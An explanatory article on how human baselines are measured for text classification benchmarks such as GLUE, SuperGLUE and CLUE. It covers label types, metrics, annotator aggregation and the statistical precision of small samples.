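# Human performance baselines for text classification benchmarks, and what it means when models outperform annotators

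## What is a human baseline, and why do text classification benchmarks report one?

A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark when they do the same task as the models, on the same test texts and under the same metric. In text classification, the task is to pick a label for a text from a fixed list. Benchmark creators usually ask a few people to label a sample of the test texts, compare their answers with the labels the benchmark counts as correct, and report the result beside the models' scores. People outscore the models on some benchmarks but trail them by a wide margin on others, even on tasks that seem to require only reading.

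### Tasks, texts and models

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a classifier as taking an input and a fixed set of classes and returning one of the classes. Spam filtering is classification with two labels. Identifying the language of a web page and choosing a library subject heading for a book are also classification, with many more labels.

The makers of a dataset split its texts into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it learned. Developers often keep a third portion, the development set, for tuning. Each text has a gold label, which is the label the benchmark counts as correct. The model uses the gold labels during training but not during testing, when its score depends on how often its predictions match them.

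Two kinds of model appear in most current comparisons. The first is a fine-tuned transformer, which starts as a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. The best-known example of such a language model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Researchers then train this model further on a task's labelled examples, adjusting its weights until its predictions fit the gold labels, and the resulting model does only that task. The second kind is a large language model (LLM) such as GPT-5, which generates text of any kind, so a researcher can ask it for a label. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt describes the task and lists the labels but includes no labelled examples.

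*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned models with prompted LLMs on the same test sets. The fine-tuned sentiment model was trained on 13,000 labelled sentences from parliamentary debates, while the LLMs got only the task description and label definitions and had to answer with a digit. On sentiment, most of the LLMs did as well as the fine-tuned model or better. On genre and topic, where the labels follow a particular set of guidelines, the fine-tuned models beat most of the LLMs. Fine-tuning also remains in use because of its cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster than prompting.

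The difference matters for human baselines because an annotator's position is close to that of a prompted LLM. An annotator is anyone who assigns labels to texts, whether a crowd worker, a trained assistant or an expert. Annotators typically get a page of instructions, the label names and perhaps a handful of examples, which is far less than a model trained on 13,000 labeled examples gets.

### Where gold labels come from

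Jurafsky and Martin define gold labels as the labels that humans have assigned. Many benchmarks fit this definition. For example, someone reads a tweet and decides that it is hateful, and the dataset records that decision as a judgment label.

Many other benchmarks use metadata labels, which are copied from a record about the text instead of assigned by someone who read it. For example, a researcher might label a news article with the name of the site that published it. Website sections, publication dates and hashtags can also serve as labels. Because nobody has to read the texts to label them, these datasets can be very large. *NatCat* (Chu, Stratos and Gimpel, 2020) pairs more than two million Stack Exchange questions with the section of the site where each was posted, and more than seven million Reddit titles with the forum where each appeared.

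Human annotation and metadata labels are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a survey of how papers in social computing report their training labels, reserved the term "human annotation" for data "that humans made for the purpose of the classification problem", which excluded most uses of metadata. Its reviewers still hesitated over tweets that researchers had sorted by the hashtags #ProChoice and #ProLife. They decided to count these as human annotation because the people tweeting had in effect labelled themselves. But if human annotation requires someone to read the tweet in order to decide its stance, the hashtag is a metadata label.

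What counts as a mistake depends on which kind of label a benchmark uses. With judgment labels, an annotator's "wrong" answer is a disagreement with other readers, because people produce both the gold labels and the human baseline, though usually a different group produces each. With metadata labels, a wrong answer is a disagreement with a record, which may be accurate even if the text gives no clue to it. For example, an article may have gone online on a Tuesday without anything in its text suggesting the day.

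Researchers can also misinterpret records. *How we do things with words* (2019) gives the example of a down vote on a social media post, which might mean that the post is offensive or only that the voter disagreed with it.

Both kinds of label depend on label conventions, which are habits of the people who made the labels that nobody could deduce from the text and label names alone. One newspaper files a story about a hospital's debts under Economy, while another files it under Health. A team labelling hate speech may have agreed that insults aimed at politicians do not count. A model can learn these conventions from thousands of training examples, but an annotator who never sees the training set has to guess them.

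### Accuracy, macro-F1, chance level and kappa

Accuracy is the share of texts whose predicted label matches the gold label. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 tweets are harmless and 10 are hateful, a program that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of 0.90. The problem grows as the class that matters gets rarer. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through a test set with 1% positive cases, where always predicting the negative class gives an accuracy of 0.990.

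A program can't get a high macro-F1 by labeling every tweet harmless. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of texts given the label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that were given the label). Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes F1 as twice the number of correct answers for the class, divided by the number of times the classifier predicted the class plus the number of times the class occurs. For "harmless" the program gets 2 × 90 / (100 + 90), or about 0.95. For "hateful" it gets 0, since it never found one. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, here about 0.47, so the ten hateful tweets count as much as the ninety harmless ones.

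A human reading the same tweets might find 8 of the 10 hateful ones and wrongly flag 12 harmless ones. That reader would score higher on one metric and lower on the other than the program that labeled the tweets without reading them.

| Who answers | Accuracy | F1 for "hateful" | F1 for "harmless" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "harmless" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
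| Program that answers "hateful" for a random tenth of the tweets (expected scores) | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Reader who finds 8 of 10 and wrongly flags 12 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The reader has lower accuracy than the program that always answers "harmless" but a far higher macro-F1, so the same answers can make a human baseline look poor or respectable. Opitz points out that some researchers also use the name macro-F1 for a different calculation, in which they average precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The reader in the table scores 0.75 by that formula instead of 0.73. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases, so a human score and a model score are comparable only if the same formula produced both.

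Chance level is the score that guessing without reading the text would get. With six equally common labels, random guessing has an expected accuracy of one in six, about 0.17. When some labels are more common than others, always choosing the most common one does better than random guessing. In the Bosnian sentiment test set that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used, always answering "negative" would be right for 47.9% of the sentences. Their English set of parliamentary speeches has 22 topics, and always choosing the largest would be right for only 6.4% of the speeches.

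Opitz shows that guessing scores a macro-F1 of at most one divided by the number of classes, and reaches that maximum only when the guesser uses each label as often as it occurs. The middle row of the table shows this case for two classes, with a score of exactly 0.50. A macro-F1 of 0.30 is worse than good guessing on a two-class task, but well above the guessing maximum of about 0.17 on a six-class task, so readers need to know the number of labels to interpret a human baseline.

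Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond the level expected by chance. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) gives the formula as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 texts and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

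The chance figure depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Two people who each use two labels equally often will agree on half the texts by luck. Two people who each call only a tenth of the tweets hateful will agree by luck on 82 in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If this pair agrees on 80 of the 100 tweets, kappa is slightly negative, about −0.11. Their raw agreement looks high even though they did not agree on a single hateful tweet.

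Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong, especially when the gold labels come from metadata. Two readers might confidently attribute the same articles to a certain tabloid because of their style, while the record shows that a different site published them. Their kappa would be high but their accuracy low. This is less likely on a benchmark with judgment labels, because the gold labels also come from readers' judgments.

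### Headroom and hardness

A model's score is hard to interpret by itself. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured people on tasks built for text embedding models. They note that standard metrics put the top of the scale at a perfect 1.0, as if everyone agreed on the right answers. People often disagree on real language tasks, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether 0.85 is excellent, mediocre or already higher than annotators achieve. A human score gives them a reference point other than 1.0.

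How reliable a human baseline is depends on how the comparison is made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools, and using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Text classification benchmarks seldom come close to this. They also don't usually recruit champions, as IBM did when it matched Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) write in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that language researchers often estimate human performance "naively or vaguely" and then treat the estimate as an established mark for systems to beat.

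Benchmark makers collect human baselines for two purposes. One is to measure headroom, the gap between the best current score and the best achievable score. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, did this for GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, and found that people scored a few points higher than the best model. A model overtook them within months, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, responded by building a harder successor. The other purpose is to show that a task is hard. Kydlíček and Libovický (2023), in *A Dataset and Strong Baselines for Classification of Czech News Texts*, which introduced the CZE-NEC dataset, tested people "to verify the task difficulty" and took their low scores as evidence that the tasks are challenging.

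Whether a low human score makes a task suitable for a benchmark depends on the benchmark's purpose. When Wang and colleagues chose tasks for SuperGLUE, they excluded those that people could not do without extensive training. They wanted tasks that people do well and machines do badly, because only on those does the human score prove that a better score is possible. Someone who wants to show that a task is hard would instead look for a low human score.

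Suppose people score 0.50 on a benchmark and a model scores 0.80. For researchers who use the human score to measure room for improvement, the model has passed the human level and the field can move on to something harder. But the result also shows that 0.50 was never the ceiling, so the human score no longer indicates how much the model could still improve.

If a model does much better than people who can read the texts perfectly well, the difficulty of the task is an odd explanation for the low human score. The information needed to choose the right label must have been in the texts or the training set, and the annotators either missed it or never had it. If it was in the training set, where thousands of gold labels reveal the labeling conventions, then the human score measures how hard the labels are to guess without those examples rather than how hard the texts are to understand.

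## How do researchers measure human accuracy on a test sample?

The researchers who run a human baseline decide how much the annotators will know. They write the instructions, pick the people, set the pay and choose how many solved examples to show, and some of these decisions can move the score by ten points or more. The basic procedure is much the same from one benchmark to the next:

1. Draw a random sample from the test set. Labelling the whole set usually costs too much, and a random sample has, on average, the same mix of easy and hard texts.
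2. Write instructions that describe the task and define each label, usually with an example or two.
3. Let annotators practise on texts from the development set, where they may see the gold labels, and turn away people who do badly.
4. Give each sampled text to several annotators, who label it without seeing the gold label or each other's answers.
5. Combine their answers, most often by majority vote.
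6. Score the combined answers against the gold labels, using the same metric as for the models.

### GLUE

Nangia and Bowman followed this procedure for all nine GLUE tasks in 2019. They hired non-expert crowd workers through the Hybrid platform, at an average of $17 an hour for the main task. For CoLA, where the annotator decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, they told workers to ignore the topic and judge only whether the sentence sounded fluent. They also told workers when a task's labels were equally common.

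Each worker practised on 20 development examples per task, five to a page, with a button that revealed the gold labels. Workers who scored below 65% could not continue. The threshold was deliberately low because the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the labels. It excluded workers who made no effort but did little to select good ones.

The workers who passed then labelled 500 random test examples per task, or 145 for WNLI, which has a very small test set. Five workers labelled each example, and Nangia and Bowman used the majority label. On a task with three labels, about 2% of the examples ended in a tie, so they chose whichever tied label was more common in the development set. They then sent the answers privately to GLUE's organisers for scoring.

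People averaged 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird, a variant of BERT that led the ranking at the time. People beat both models on six of the nine tasks. In the table, CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with the gold labels, multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracy in percent.

| Task | What the annotator decides | Training examples | People | BERT, all training examples | BERT, at most 1,000 examples |
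|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 77.8 |
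| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 86.6 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| WNLI | Whom or what does the pronoun refer to? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | | | 87.1 | 80.5 | 70.7 |

The last column comes from a second experiment. The annotators had seen 20 examples of each task, while BERT had trained on as many as 393,000, so Nangia and Bowman retrained it with the training sets capped at 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples. With 5,000, it still beat people on QQP. With 1,000, 50 times as many as the annotators saw, it trailed them on all nine tasks. BERT's wins therefore depended on the size of its training sets.

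QQP is the clearest case. Nangia and Bowman did not have the guidelines behind its gold labels, and when they tried to infer a simple rule from the data, they found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels. A reader could defend different answers for some pairs. For example, the gold labels treat "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as the same question, but "What should you do if you meet an alien?" and a question about the first conversation between humans and aliens as different.

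They also rescored people and BERT on only the examples where all five annotators agreed, which should remove many of the cases that the instructions left unclear. People's score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. On QQP, BERT's lead in F1 shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. If the removed examples had simply been hard to understand, removing them should have helped BERT about as much as it helped people.

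### SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues kept the two-step design of practice followed by annotation, but with longer practice and stricter screening. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers could practise on up to 30 development examples, checking each answer against the gold label. To qualify for the main task, a worker had to complete at least five and score at or above the median of everyone who practised. This removed roughly the weaker half, so the result describes above-average crowd workers, not typical ones. Workers earned an average of $23.75 an hour.

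For four of the eight tasks, Wang and colleagues took 100 random test examples from each, had five qualified workers label every example, and used the majority label as the human answer. For WSC, one of the four, the workers labelled the full test set of 146 examples instead. Wang and colleagues took the human scores for the other four tasks from earlier papers, including Nangia and Bowman's score for RTE.

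On SuperGLUE, people averaged 89.8 and the best BERT baseline averaged 71.5. The gap was that large partly because Wang and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which BERT beat their annotators or came close. On PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, BERT had reached 91.9% accuracy and people 84%. On a task of detecting insincere Quora questions, BERT's F1 was 67.2 and people's was 66.7. Wang and colleagues caution that their human scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were, so some of the excluded tasks might have stayed in with better instructions.

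### What models later did on both

By early July 2019 a model had scored 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the human baseline. Shavrina and Malykh (2021) report in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* that by May 2021 the top score was 90.8 and the human baseline ranked 16th.

SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 went unbeaten for about a year and a half. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed it on December 29, 2020, with 89.9, as reported in *DeBERTa* (2020), and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a week later. In October 2022, Vega v2, a model from the Chinese company JD.com, reached 91.3, according to Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*.

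| Task | Test examples people labelled | People | Best BERT baseline (2019) | DeBERTa (January 2021) | Vega v2 (October 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| CB (does a clause follow from the text?) | 100 of 250 | 98.9 | 90.4 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| COPA (pick the cause or effect) | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC (which answers are true?) | 166 of 166 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
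| ReCoRD (fill in a missing name) | 10,000 of 10,000 | 91.7 | 72.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| RTE (does a sentence follow?) | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 146 of 146 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Official average | | 89.8 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 91.3 |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a model can beat the human average without beating people on every task. In January 2021, people still scored higher than DeBERTa on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. DeBERTa's lead in the average came from MultiRC, whose official score combines F1 with the share of questions answered entirely correctly. DeBERTa's combined score was 76.0, compared with 66.9 for people. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. Vega v2 beat the human average even without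 MultiRC, though people still scored higher on COPA, WiC and WSC.

Shavrina and Malykh objected to the averaging itself. They recalculated the rankings with geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more than a plain average does, and people came first on both benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, however, this result depends on two diagnostic sets they added, which the official average leaves out and on which people did far better than DeBERTa. With those sets included, even the plain average puts people first, by 89.4 to 88.3. With only the eight official tasks, the geometric mean leaves DeBERTa ahead, by 89.9 to 89.1.

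### How the choices move the score

Annotators with more expertise can score much higher. On CoLA, Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3.

The difference was much larger when Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked annotators whether a person or an LLM had written an article. The labels are metadata, since the researchers know where each article came from. Four annotators who rarely or never used LLMs for writing caught 56.7% of the AI-written articles but also flagged about half of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used LLMs for writing caught 92.7% and rarely flagged a human-written article. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

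The groups were small, and Russell and colleagues looked for four of the five experts only after one frequent user had done almost perfectly. Still, a benchmark maker who hired only the four non-experts would have reported that people cannot do this task. The non-experts' confidence would not have revealed the problem, since they rated it 4.03 out of 5 on average, against 4.39 for the experts.

Practice helps most when annotators learn whether they were right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which one a person had written. They randomly chose who would see the correct answer after each pair. Over 17 pairs, people without feedback got 55.4% right and people with feedback got 65.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose during the session only in the feedback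 group.

Several people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, probably because they had a mistaken idea of how AI writes. When people in this group were most confident, they did worse than chance. An annotator guessing at a label convention could make the same kind of error, and without feedback nothing would correct it.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) compared three kinds of training for a similar task, and only training with worked examples improved accuracy significantly. It raised accuracy by 0.086 on stories but only 0.019 on news, so the benefit of 20 or 30 practice items may range from large to almost none, depending on the task.

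Time limits can affect measured human accuracy, but few papers report them. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people questions about pictures under different viewing conditions. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people in the first condition and 6 beat people in the second. The study used pictures rather than text, but an annotator who skims an article to keep up a decent hourly rate will also miss details that a model processes every time.

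A longer list of classes lowers scores because it reduces the chance level and gives annotators more definitions to remember. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that when annotators may give a text several labels, their agreement falls sharply as the number of labels grows, even after correction for chance. An annotator who forgets that a label exists will never choose it, which usually lowers macro-F1 more than accuracy.

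Researchers can reduce annotators' workload by shortening the list of labels. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) compared a small set of emotion labels, a large one and a pre-filtered one. The pre-filtered set took annotators little time and effort, and their choices from it matched choices from the large set about twice as well as choices from the small set did. But shortening the list changes the task. When Wang and colleagues tried out a task with a very large label set for SuperGLUE, they showed workers one label at a time and asked whether it applied. A human score on that yes/no question is not comparable with a model's score on the full list.

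Whether annotators may look things up matters most for metadata labels, such as the publisher of a news article. Someone who searches for a sentence from the article may find the original page and score well without judging the text at all. On other tasks, outside research is part of doing the work well. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgment in designing experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. It barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Annotators for text classification baselines get much less preparation, so "human performance" is a much weaker standard there.

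### The objections of Declerck and colleagues

Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD and concluded that the comparisons between people and models were unfair, mostly to people. They add that without better experiments, nobody can claim that people are still ahead either.

Their most prominent complaint is that people and models answered different sets of questions. Models were scored on the full test sets, but on five of the eight SuperGLUE tasks people labelled only part of the test set, and on BoolQ only 3% of it. A random sample does not favour either side on average, so the problem is mainly that the human score is imprecise. With 100 examples, one answer changes the score by a full percentage point, and DeBERTa's lead over people on BoolQ was 1.4 points.

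Researchers have combined annotators' labels in different ways. Most SuperGLUE tasks use a majority vote, but the WiC score is the average of four individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. SuperGLUE's official human average therefore mixes a typical individual's accuracy on one task with a group's accuracy on others. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the gold labels, which probably underestimates what people can do.

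Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves; the MultiRC paper does not report it. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay might explain some of the weak human scores. This is plausible, since people paid by the item earn more by hurrying. But none of these studies varied pay on the same task, and the better-paid SuperGLUE workers also faced stricter screening, so the size of the effect is unknown.

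The last objection is that some gold labels are wrong or inconsistent. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the gold answer is yes. One MultiRC question lists both "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" as possible answers, and the gold labels mark one as true and the other as false. An annotator who reads carefully will lose points on such items, while a model may not if the training set has similar errors.

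Declerck and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen, and most of the participants disagreed with the gold label on three of them. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate for the benchmark. Declerck and colleagues did not count the errors in the other datasets, but they describe one kind of flaw as very frequent in MultiRC, the task that raised DeBERTa's score above the human score in 2021.

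### What researchers leave out of their reports

Readers can allow for weaknesses like these only if researchers describe what they did. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, based on research about measurement and AI evaluation. They applied it to 115 published baselines for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as LLMs. (This count is from the conference version of the paper and differs in other versions.) They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

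The same gaps appear outside text. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks that test models with questions about images. Of the 49 that include a human baseline, only one gives a time limit, and 28 omit the number of participants. Kang and colleagues note that the studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers also have to report a measure of uncertainty for the human score and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

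Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing each annotator's labels along with the final score. Other researchers could then compare the best annotator with the worst, or replace a majority vote with an average and see how much the human baseline changes.

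## How much do sample size and the way of combining annotators change the result?

*CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese language-understanding benchmark, reports both individual and combined annotator scores for five of its nine tasks, so readers can recalculate the human baseline under a different rule. Three annotators practised on 30 to 50 development examples per task, discussed their mistakes, and then labelled 100 random test examples.

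Two of the tasks are topic classification with many labels. In TNEWS, annotators choose which of 15 categories a news title belongs to, and in IFLYTEK, which of 119 categories fits an app's description. Xu and colleagues had already filtered out the texts that a small model found easy. The other three tasks have two possible answers. In CSL, annotators decide whether all the listed keywords really belong to a scientific abstract. In AFQMC, they decide whether two customer questions mean the same thing, and in CLUEWSC2020, whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. The model in the table is RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, which had the best average of the nine fine-tuned transformers that Xu and colleagues tested.

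| Task | Three annotators | Their average | Their majority vote | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | 57, 66, 73 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 58.61 |
| IFLYTEK | 54, 80, 50 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 62.98 |
| CSL | 93, 80, 67 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 82.13 |
| AFQMC | 83, 81, 76 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 76.55 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | 94, 97, 95 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 81.38 |

Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as the human score, which put people ahead on all five tasks. If they had used the average, the model would have won on IFLYTEK and CSL with the same human answers. ALBERT-xxlarge did slightly better than the model in the table on TNEWS (59.46) and CSL (83.63), and the majority vote leads it by only 0.4 points on CSL.

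### Which question each human score answers

| Human score | Question it answers | IFLYTEK result (model: 62.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the individuals | How well does one annotator from this group typically do? | 61.3, model ahead |
| Majority vote | How well does a panel of this size do? | 66.0, people ahead |
| Best individual | Can any person reach this score? | 80.0, people far ahead |
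| Each person against the others | Does the model agree with the group as well as a member of the group does? | Requires the individual labels |

A majority vote is more accurate than the average annotator when annotators make their mistakes on different texts. Suppose three people each get 80% right on a task with two labels, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and that of five such people is right 94.2% of the time. The human baseline therefore rises with the size of the panel.

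Annotators tend to mislabel the same texts. If the three annotators' mistakes had been unrelated, a majority vote would have scored about 90 on AFQMC and about 91 on CSL, based on their individual scores. It actually scored 81 and 84. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the annotators make, whether the cause is a hard text, a label convention nobody guessed or a wrong gold label.

Voting can also score lower than the best annotator. On IFLYTEK, the second annotator scored 80, but the panel scored only 66 because the other two were much weaker. IFLYTEK has 119 categories, so three people can easily choose three different labels, and the score then depends on how the researchers break the tie.

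The best individual's score is the most useful one for measuring how much a model could still improve. One person who scores 80 on IFLYTEK shows that a score 17 points above the model's is possible. But picking the best person after seeing the test scores selects for luck as well as skill. If three people each had a true accuracy of 66% and made independent errors on 100 texts, the best of them would score about 70 on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best annotator on the practice texts and reporting that person's score on the test texts.

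Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a way to compare a model with human annotators when there are no gold labels. They leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. Suppose the model and two annotators label an article "sport" and a third annotator labels it "health". If they leave out the "health" annotator, the model matches both remaining annotators and the person left out matches neither, so the model wins. If they leave out one of the "sport" annotators, that person and the model each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

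The researchers repeat this for every text and every annotator. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after an allowance in its favour because its labels are cheaper. This allowance means a model can pass even if it agrees with the group slightly less well than people do.

This comparison suits judgment labels but is much less useful for metadata labels, because a model that agrees with the annotators can still contradict the recorded metadata.

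Calderon and colleagues' test also requires the same people to label every text, which is unusual in crowdsourcing. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *AltRA-Test* that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of this kind of test. Their alternative draws at least three human labels for each text, replaces one of them with the model's label, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, the model passes only if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

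### How precise is a score on 100 texts?

If the same three people had labelled another 100 texts from the test set, they would have got a somewhat different score. A confidence interval shows how large that difference could plausibly be. For accuracy, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which El Assadi and colleagues used for their human scores. Its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

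Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the majority vote on IFLYTEK, p is 0.66 and n is 100. The term z²/2n is 0.019, the part after the ± sign is 0.095, and the denominator is 1.038. The lower end is (0.66 + 0.019 − 0.095) / 1.038, or 56.3%, and the upper end is 74.5%.

The model's 62.98 lies well inside this range, so 100 texts are too few to tell whether the panel or the model is better on IFLYTEK. On TNEWS, 71 correct answers out of 100 give an interval from 61.5% to 79.0%. Both models' scores fall below it, so the panel's lead there is unlikely to be due to which texts Xu and colleagues sampled. The intervals for CSL (75.6% to 89.9%) and AFQMC (72.2% to 87.5%) contain the models' scores. People are clearly ahead on only two of the five tasks, TNEWS and CLUEWSC2020.

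The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when scores are close to 100%. For 98 correct answers out of 100, its upper end is 100.7%, and for 100 out of 100 it has no width. The Wilson interval for a perfect score on 100 texts runs from 96.3% to 100%. People got 100 out of 100 on SuperGLUE's COPA task, so DeBERTa's score of 98.4% is compatible with a tie.

Larger samples help, but slowly, because halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many texts.

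| Texts labelled | 95% interval for a score of 66% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 52.2% to 77.6% |
| 100 | 56.3% to 74.5% |
| 400 | 61.2% to 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.0% to 68.9% |

On IFLYTEK, the panel would have needed to label about 1,000 texts for a score of 66% to be clearly higher than 62.98%. With three annotators, that means 3,000 labels instead of 300.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in comparisons between models in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They focus on power, the probability that a study will detect a real difference, and note that researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. With 100 texts and scores of around 60%, a human panel and a model with a precisely known score have to differ by about 14 points for the study to reach 80% power.

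Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true difference. On 100 texts with scores in this range, a difference has to be about 10 points to count as significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant result will be about twice that.

### Why the interval says little about people in general

The Wilson interval treats the annotators as fixed, so it doesn't show what three other people would have scored. On IFLYTEK the annotators' scores ranged from 50 to 80. Three equally good people would typically differ by only a few points on the same 100 texts, so these three must have differed in skill, effort or how they understood the categories.

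The average person's score can be roughly estimated by treating the three annotators as a random sample. With only three values, the 95% interval (from the t-distribution, the usual choice for very small samples) runs from 21% to above 100% on IFLYTEK, so it rules out almost nothing. On TNEWS it runs from 45% to 85%, which includes the model's score. The TNEWS result therefore supports the claim that this panel beat the model, but not the claim that people in general do.

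Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because annotators are rarely a random sample of any population. El Assadi and colleagues' annotators were co-authors of the paper, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. A single person labelled each task in languages other than English. The Arabic sentiment annotator scored 95.0%, with an interval from 83.5% to 98.6%. That interval estimates how he would do on more Arabic texts, not how other Arabic speakers would do.

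Collecting several labels per text doesn't solve this if researchers treat every label as independent evidence. Someone who misunderstands a category will get it wrong on every text where it comes up. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) used the bootstrap to test how much this matters. This method draws many new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time to measure how much it varies.

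Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and tested whether they could detect the difference in accuracy using 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 annotators had rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they sampled whole annotators, which preserves each person's rating habits. On a dataset of social media comments, they needed five times as many ratings to detect a difference in accuracy once they accounted for the batches that annotators had worked through.

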